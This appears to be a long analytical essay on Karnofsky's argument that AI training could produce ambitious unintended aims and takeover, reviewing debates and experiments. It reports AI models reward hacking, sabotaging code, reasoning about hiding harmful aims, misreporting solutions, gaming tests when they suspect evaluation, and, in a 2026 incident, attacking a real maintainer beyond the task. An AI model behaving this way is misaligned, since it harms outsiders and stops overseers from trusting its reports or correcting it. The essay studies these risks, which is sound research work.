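Someone who appears to be Daniel Kokotajlo, who later led the *AI 2027* forecast, replied that the commenter was unfairly shifting the burden of proof. He thought the surprising hypothesis was "benign priors", the idea that training can't find powerful goal-directed behavior even though such behavior would earn more reward. The commenter answered that training might find the behavior but still not favor it, because the extra reward was too small.

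Who has the burden of proof depends on the claim. Karnofsky says that disaster is more likely than not under his assumptions, so he needs some reason to think that the prior doesn't strongly favor good behavior. A company that wants to call its training safe needs a reason to think that the prior strongly favors good behavior.

The commenter gave several reasons to doubt that the prior is malign. AIs learn behaviors, and a distribution that seems natural over behaviors might look very strange as a distribution over goals. Developers also keep the designs that worked on smaller models and easier tasks, which changes what later models tend to learn. And the strongest systems start as language models, so their prior approximates the text that people write. Kokotajlo said he hoped the commenter was right, but replied that these points mostly show how little anyone knows about the prior and give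 no reason to think it benign.

*How likely are malign priors over objectives*, an unfinished survey posted the same month, checks five well-known texts on AI risk for the assumption and calls its absence from Cotra's post "notable". It classes her argument as one in which the rewards themselves favor dangerous objectives, which is fair, since she relies on a large $\Delta$. The survey finds none of the arguments for malign priors conclusive.

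### Counting aims

One defense of malign priors is that there are more bad aims than good ones. The survey quotes a version by Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher, who compares deceptive models to Blaise Pascal, the philosopher who argued for believing in God because of the possible reward. A model like Pascal behaves well as a means to some other aim. That aim could be almost anything, so there are "a huge number of Pascals" and comparatively few models that have good behavior itself as their aim.

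The commenter under Karnofsky's post applied this kind of reasoning to a self-driving taxi trained on passengers' star ratings. Of the driving policies that earn good ratings, far more break traffic rules or cheat the system than drive properly. If the number of policies of each kind determined which one training produced, the result would be a terrible taxi. Developers avoid this by building a safe car first and then adjusting it, within limits, to please passengers. The commenter granted that deceptive policies might outnumber good ones so heavily in more capable systems that this approach would fail, but considered that speculative.

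Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope made a more general case in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024), observing that the same reasoning would prove that neural networks can't learn anything useful. A network that sorts pictures into cats and dogs could label 1,000 new pictures in $2^{1000}$ ways, all compatible with perfect performance on the training pictures. Fewer than one in $10^{150}$ of these labelings is even 90% correct. By this counting argument, the network should do no better than chance on new pictures, but in practice networks do far better.

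Hubinger objected that Belrose and Pope had counted the wrong things. He argued that one should count settings of the network's weights, or programs weighted by their simplicity, and that many more of those produce simple, sensible labelings. This defends counting as a method, but the conclusion no longer follows easily, because someone must now show that deceptive models are simpler or take up more of the space of weights. Nobody has measured this for advanced systems. Belrose and Pope's rebuttal defeats the argument from an unweighted count, but it doesn't show that training will find the intended aim, because a network can generalize well on pictures and still learn the wrong thing from biased ratings.

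Richard Ngo, whose paper is also in the survey, gave a different reason why AIs might develop ambitious aims. He expected AIs to extend their goals to larger scales for the same reason that they extend their skills to new tasks. The survey objects that using a skill in a new setting is doing the same thing in a different context, whereas pursuing a larger goal is doing a different thing.

### Wheaton's estimate

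David Wheaton argues in *Deceptive Alignment is <1% Likely by Default* (2023) that training is unlikely to produce deceptive alignment, in which a model with an unintended aim behaves well in training so that it can pursue that aim later. He argues that this requires a model to plan for the long term and understand its own training before it adopts the goal its developers are training it toward. Wheaton expects the model to adopt the intended goal first. By predicting text, a language model learns a great deal about what people want, so he thinks further training can give it the intended goal early, before it has a long-term aim that would give it a reason to deceive its developers.

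This is a good answer to stories in which a model starts with an alien aim and then learns about humans. It is less persuasive when the ratings are mistaken, since training may then steer the model toward a goal close to the intended one and keep rewarding the ways it differs. The estimate also covers only deceptive alignment, but a model could pursue an unintended aim openly, or without reasoning about its training.

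### What experiments have found

In November 2025, MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic published *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL*. Reward hacking means getting a high score by exploiting a flaw in the grading instead of doing the task. The researchers gave a model documents describing ways to cheat on programming tasks, such as making a program exit early with a signal that the grader counts as success. They then trained the model by reinforcement learning on tasks from Anthropic's real training that they knew were vulnerable to this kind of cheating.

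The model learned to cheat, and at about the same point it began to misbehave in ways nobody had trained it to. When asked about its goals, it reasoned in about half of its responses about hiding harmful aims behind an acceptable answer. When the researchers had it work on code for their own project, it tried to sabotage it 12% of the time. Ordinary RLHF afterward made it behave well in chat-style conversations, but it still misbehaved in more complex tasks where it acted on its own.

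Preventing the cheating and making the safety training more varied both reduced the broader misbehavior. More surprisingly, telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this setting reduced it by 75 to 90%, even though the model still cheated more than 99% of the time.

This supports Karnofsky's worry that rewarding the wrong behavior can have effects far beyond that behavior. But the last result is hard to explain if rewards alone determine aims, because the model was rewarded for the same cheating and turned out very differently after the instructions changed. The researchers' explanation is that the model had learned to associate cheating with other bad conduct, and that permission to cheat broke the association. If so, the commenter was right that text shapes the prior, though here text made the problem worse as well as offering a remedy.

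Wheaton's figure looks too low for training of this kind. But the experiment wasn't a default case, because the researchers supplied the knowledge of cheating and chose tasks vulnerable to it. They also measured actions and written reasoning, which may not reflect a stable aim in Karnofsky's sense.

Good values can also carry over to situations unlike those in training. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov and colleagues (May 2026) experimented on older Claude models. Training a model to advise people on ethical dilemmas reduced its own misbehavior to about zero on a test made of fictional dilemmas, even though giving advice is a different task from acting. Training on stories about AIs behaving well also helped, as did training on documents about the constitution in which Anthropic sets out how Claude should act and why. Training a model instead on cases resembling the test improved its test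 score but not its results on separate audits. A developer who looked only at the test would have chosen the wrong method, or at least been unable to tell which was better.

*Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), from the Anthropic team that studies what happens inside the company's models, is less encouraging. In it, Jack Lindsey wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character often affect it only in narrow contexts. This is a remark in a statement of research priorities, so it is weaker evidence than an experiment, but it comes from people who work closely with the models. The remark is compatible with the May result, which showed that some training carries over widely and some doesn't.

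Poor generalization is also not enough to show that an AI has the kind of aims Karnofsky predicts. If training in good values affects a model's behavior in only some situations, its behavior elsewhere depends on whatever else it has learned, which might be harmless habits or something like the sabotage in the 2025 study. His argument requires the behavior in those other situations to come from aims that are consistent and ambitious enough to guide long-term plans, and none of these experiments tested for that.

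## Why unintended aims could lead to takeover, and why warnings might mislead

In the Cold Takes essay, Karnofsky argues that if training gives an AI an ambitious aim that nobody intended, the AI would try to take control of the world instead of just doing its job badly. His reason is that controlling the world would help with almost any aim, and so would making sure that nobody can switch the AI off or heavily modify it. He quotes the AI researcher Stuart Russell: "You can't fetch the coffee if you're dead." This idea is called instrumental convergence, and it doesn't require the AI to value power for its own sake. An AI that aims to produce paperclips has a reason to keep itself running because it can't produce any when it's off.

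People who want to get rich don't usually try to conquer the world first. Karnofsky thinks this is partly because they couldn't, and he argued in an earlier post that advanced AIs could. He also thinks at least some people wouldn't do it even if they could, because it would feel wrong. He doubts that training would reliably give an AI the same scruples, since developers can punish only the power grabs they notice and stop. The step from unintended aims to takeover therefore depends on his argument about mistaken ratings as well as on instrumental convergence.

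Karnofsky grants that some aims give an AI no reason to seek control. Some are easy to satisfy, such as sitting in a particular chair for five minutes. Others rule out excessive power, such as winning the world chess championship "fair and square". He thinks neither kind is likely to come from training that pushes AIs toward ever more ambitious results, though he says he hasn't defended this as tightly as he could. The chess exception appears in a footnote, but it is important because developers want a similar aim: an assistant that does what its user asks within limits the user would accept. If training can instill those limits, the argument that AI would aim for takeover fails even for a very ambitious AI.

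### Selection for ambition

Another footnote describes how AIs with modest aims might give way to ambitious ones. Karnofsky imagines an AI that aims to double its computing power. It performs well for its users so that it stays in use until it gets a chance to do this. Once it succeeds, perhaps by hacking or by persuading someone to help, it has no reason to keep performing well, so its developers modify or replace it. After many rounds of this, the AIs still in use are the ones whose aims are harder to achieve. Eventually those aims are so hard that controlling the world would help achieve them.

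An example with invented numbers shows how fast this might work. Suppose 1% of new AIs have aims that call for world control and the rest have modest ones. In each round, half of the AIs with modest aims achieve them, and developers replace those AIs with new ones from the same mixture. After 10 rounds, about 6% of the AIs in use have dangerous aims, and after 100 rounds, about 40% do. The selection is slow unless developers base each new AI on the ones that lasted longest. Companies also retire models that still perform well when they have a better one, which weakens the selection further.

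A bigger problem is that the story favors aims that never run out, and such aims don't have to be grand. An AI that aims to answer each question well always has another question to answer, so it would last as many rounds as one that wants to rule the world.

Karnofsky writes that he finds this part of the essay "reasonably convincing, but less so than the rest of the piece", and that more detailed discussions also tend to be inconclusive. Eliezer Yudkowsky and others argue that certain theorems about rational choice imply that a sufficiently intelligent AI would be maximizing something. Karnofsky doesn't rely on this argument. He suspects there is something important in it, but he hasn't found a version that convinces him.

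### Short-term aims and slightly wrong ones

Katja Grace's *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022), published three months before Karnofsky's essay, lists gaps in the general argument for existential risk from AI. Several of them apply to this step.

One objection is that taking over the world is only worthwhile for an AI with long-term goals. A chess player who cares most about winning her current timed game shouldn't spend that time gathering resources to invest in playing better. People often plan years ahead but rarely a hundred years, so Grace thinks companies may have little reason to train AIs for very long-term goals. She grants that training on short-term goals might still produce long-term ones.

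Karnofsky's "ambition" assumption was meant to cover this, but his later doubts about open-ended training support Grace's objection. Still, even an AI that only aims to make a business succeed over the next five years has a reason to gather money and influence during that time and to avoid being shut down. Grace's objection is therefore stronger against a permanent takeover than against smaller power grabs.

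Grace also questions how single-mindedly an AI would pursue a goal. She imagines an AI that behaves like a person trying to make Walmart profitable. It forecasts sales and makes strategic plans, but it doesn't build nanotechnology to manipulate everybody's brains, because that isn't the kind of behavior it learned. This AI has an aim in Karnofsky's sense, but his definition doesn't specify how widely an AI will search for plans, and takeover becomes likely only if it searches very widely.

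Her other objection concerns AIs whose values are slightly wrong. Humans differ in their values too, so an AI could differ from any given person and still be no worse than another human in charge. She compares learning values to learning faces. Someone drawing a face from memory might leave out the nose, but image generators trained on many faces almost never did, even in 2022. She couldn't think of any values that would be disastrous yet close enough to human ones for training to produce them. She makes an exception for an AI that understands its situation and only pretends to have the values its developers want, since its real values could be almost anything.

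Karnofsky's essay suggests that training could narrowly miss its target without any such pretense at the start. An AI could have mostly ordinary human values but be reluctant to seize power only when someone would notice. It would behave like a decent person nearly all the time. Grace's comparison works best if the errors in training are small and scattered. If developers can't correct errors they can't see, the errors will be concentrated in situations where nobody can stop the AI.

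### The disagreement with Nate Soares

In late 2022, Nate Soares of MIRI told Karnofsky that his drafts had missed a key difficulty of alignment. They argued about it on Slack, and Karnofsky wrote up the exchange in *Discussion with Nate Soares on a key alignment difficulty* (2023), which Soares reviewed.

They agreed that an AI is dangerous if it is powerful, seeks things like resources and protection from shutdown, and doesn't reliably avoid obviously unacceptable actions, such as deploying a bioweapon. They also agreed that pushing AIs toward ever more creative and ambitious results would probably produce this combination, because the AIs would learn to avoid such actions only where an overseer could catch them.

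They disagreed about whether gentler training could produce an AI that is both safe and able to make real progress in alignment research. As a test case, Karnofsky proposed a language model about 1,000 times the size of GPT-3. After training it to predict text, developers would use about ten episodes of reinforcement learning to make it act exactly like a particular alignment researcher, called Alice. Both men accepted that a fully faithful imitation of Alice would be safe. Karnofsky said that if this method had at least a 20% chance of producing safe, powerful AI, humanity might get lucky with other methods. If the chance was 10% or less, he said, humanity would need a major advance.

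Soares expected the imitation to go wrong. Original research leads to situations that no plan covers, where general habits help, such as gaining knowledge, keeping options open and removing obstacles. A model's training data is full of people using these habits, but it offers much less to learn Alice's scruples from. Even if Alice secretly wanted to turn the world into paperclips, she wouldn't murder random people for their money, because that would be a bad way to get paperclips. A model could therefore predict her behavior without learning that she thinks murder is wrong. In unfamiliar situations, it would also notice and correct its failures to gain power or options, but nothing would similarly correct its scruples.

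Karnofsky thought this was possible but much less likely. He thought a realistic amount of training might be enough to teach an AI not to do egregiously awful things, and that an AI could do excellent research while being "dumb in many ways" and without rethinking its own goals. Soares was about 85% confident in his position. His confidence came from repeatedly imagining how such training might go and arguing both sides, a process that is hard for others to check.

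Karnofsky and Soares discussed what might settle their disagreement. Karnofsky thought Soares should change his mind if AIs trained in roughly the usual way did alignment research that seriously engaged with the problem while still seeming silly in other respects. Karnofsky would move toward Soares's view if AIs were often lead authors of work as interesting as an average paper in *Science* or *Nature* but produced nothing comparable on alignment. Soares was less optimistic about getting a clear signal, because he considered much existing alignment research hopeless and expected they would disagree about what counted.

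A reviewer who later posted under the discussion judged that neither side had a decisive case. The reviewer noted that reinforcement learning had come to look much more important since OpenAI's o1 and o3 models succeeded. Karnofsky's ten episodes are therefore a poor guide to how companies now train AI, so even if he was right about the test case, it offers limited reassurance about real systems. The reviewer also doubted that a faithful imitation of a human would be safe, since many people would abuse unlimited power.

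### Whether many AIs would balance each other

Karnofsky thinks it is possible that no single AI could take over if many AIs have different aims, but says that counting on this would make him "very nervous". Common training methods might give AIs from different companies the same unintended aims. AIs with different aims might also cooperate against humans, then divide the world by making a deal or fighting over it. He suggests that AIs could find it easier to verify and enforce agreements with one another than with people.

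The first of these worries has some support. In 2026, evaluators found similar kinds of misconduct in models from Anthropic and OpenAI. But each model was trying to finish an assigned task, and two AIs that cut corners in the same way don't necessarily want the same thing or have a reason to work together. Karnofsky's argument shows that a balance among AIs could fail, but it gives little idea of how likely that is.

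### Fewer incidents, two explanations

Karnofsky doubts that developers can count on seeing the problem early and fixing it. He compares the risk to a coup, which is hard to observe because the plotters hide it.

In a scenario Karnofsky describes, developers catch an AI behaving deceptively early in training and penalize it, which teaches it to avoid deception that someone might notice. Companies then deploy AIs that seem helpful and honest. Some of them cause new kinds of trouble, such as embezzling money, and developers train against that too or shut those AIs down. The remaining AIs are better behaved, better at avoiding detection, or some of both. Accidents become rarer and most people relax. Even if some AIs try to take over and fail, companies racing one another would find it hard to slow down. Cotra had the same worry about Alex, the hypothetical AI in her own scenario.

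People can count only the incidents they discover. Suppose investigators find 100 incidents one year and 10 the next. If they caught half of all incidents in both years, the true number fell from 200 to 20. But if AIs got better at hiding, there could still be 200 incidents, with investigators now catching only 5% of them. To tell these cases apart, investigators need to find out how the AI behaves when it believes nobody is checking, or at least whether its behavior changes when it thinks it is being tested.

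### The July 2026 incident

The incident that Christiano discussed in his Hinton Lectures is a useful test of this argument. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) ran a cybersecurity challenge with internet access deliberately left on, and reported that agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organizations in 10 of 122 runs. Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, took 17 of those actions. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports nine such runs out of 43 with Mythos 5. Christiano's example, an attempt to get malicious code past a software maintainer, was the worst of these. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) describes it as serious but says it caused no real-world harm.

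In October, AISI published a fuller analysis by Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*. They replayed the situation in simulation, adding more and more clarifications that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. Mythos 5 continued the attack in every run, even with 16 clarifications. When they explicitly told it not to attack, it still did in 3 of 25 runs. When asked separately, it often said that an attack would harm a real person.

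Mythos 5 also tended to justify the attack to itself. It claimed that the maintainer was simulated and gave poor reasons for this, such as that his project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, though many human programmers have such files. The reasons that Järviniemi and colleagues classed as invalid always supported carrying on. They call this "motivated reasoning" and think the motive was probably to complete the assigned task.

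The incident is slightly awkward for both sides of the debate over instrumental convergence. Mythos 5 had a narrow, short-term task of the kind Grace considers safe, yet it deceived a stranger and kept going because that seemed useful. Harmful actions can therefore be useful to an AI even without a grand aim. But there is no sign that Mythos 5 aimed to gain lasting power or avoid shutdown, and it would have had nothing more to do once it finished the challenge. The incident supports only part of Karnofsky's argument, the claim that capable AIs will remove obstacles.

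The self-justifying reasoning also complicates Karnofsky's comparison to a coup, whose plotters know what they are hiding. Mythos 5 may not have been hiding anything from its testers, but its reasoning made the attack sound acceptable. Järviniemi and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that its own monitor would probably have missed similar conduct in another incident because the reasoning made that conduct sound acceptable too. Misconduct could therefore become harder to detect even if no AI plans to conceal it.

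### Better behavior, or better at recognizing tests?

AISI then tested eight models on 100 simulated scenarios. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs. Mythos 5.1 did so in one run out of 300 (0.3%), and Opus 5.5 never did. The newer models were also much more likely to suspect that they were in an alignment test, a possibility Mythos 5 had raised in only 2% of runs. Järviniemi and colleagues said they couldn't confidently credit the improvement to better alignment. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about the explanation.

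The newer models may attack less because they are safer and care more about staying within the limits of the task. A more worrying possibility is that they have learned what testers look for, and would attack more often if they didn't suspect a test. That would explain both the fall in attacks and the rise in suspicion. If the models are in fact safer, the rise in suspicion needs a separate explanation, and greater capability is a plausible one.

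A rough calculation suggests that suspicion alone would have to do a great deal of work. Assume that Mythos 5.1 never attacks when it recognizes a test and otherwise attacks as often as Mythos 5. If it recognizes a share $w$ of the tests, then

$$0.6\,(1-w) = 0.003, \quad \text{so } w = 0.995.$$

The model would have to recognize 99.5% of the scenarios as tests. That is possible, since all the scenarios were similar simulations and a model can recognize a test without mentioning it. But it seems more likely that training accounts for at least part of the drop.

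The improvement doesn't hold everywhere, though. When AISI replayed the original incident, with an attack already under way, Mythos 5.1, unlike Opus 5.5, often continued the attack even when it would say, if asked, that real people would be harmed. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* reports a separate Anthropic assessment in which Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions in about 30% of simulated runs, down from roughly 80% for an earlier Mythos model. Those tests differ from AISI's, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but anyone who had seen only the 0.3% figure would have been far too optimistic.

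Among OpenAI's models, by contrast, attempts to deliver malicious code rose from 0% of runs for GPT-5.5 to 7% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 32% for GPT-6 Astra. Karnofsky described a steady decline in visible misbehavior, which these results don't show. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of runs that the results it was seeing were fabricated, so it might behave better in situations it treated as real. But Mythos 5 wrongly described its real target as simulated, and AISI recommends treating misconduct as important evidence even when a model says that nothing is real.

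A more direct way to separate the two explanations is to change only what the model has been told about being tested. peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, did this by adding a line to a task on which Claude models tend to cheat, saying that it was part of a benchmark of agent behavior. Fable 5.1 cheated in 57% of runs without the line and 53% with it. For Fable 5.2, the rate fell from 34% to 7%. Both explanations find something here. Fable 5.2 cheated less than its predecessor even without the line, which may reflect better training, but it was also far more sensitive to being told about the test. (It may have suspected a test in some of the other runs too, in which case 34% is an underestimate of how often it would cheat unobserved.)

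The results came from a couple of days' work on one task, and peralice calls them very tentative. On a broader set of tests, Fable 5.2 cheated much less often than Opus 5.5, but some of the remaining cases that first looked like grader mistakes were real. The model had misdescribed its own solutions, giving numbers slightly different from the ones in its code. peralice's impression was that it lied and exploited weak graders about as much as Opus 5.5, and had improved mainly on the more recognizable traps. This is close to what Karnofsky feared, although lying about a programming solution is far less serious than planning a takeover.

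Developers can also look for signs of test awareness inside a model. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Anthropic found awareness of being tested shaped a substantive choice in 43% of its audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1. Some of those choices may have been harmless, such as pointing out that a scenario looked artificial, but the company gave little or no estimate of how much the awareness changed the model's behavior, or in which direction. Without that estimate, it is unclear whether a model with a good audit score behaves well in general or only in audits.
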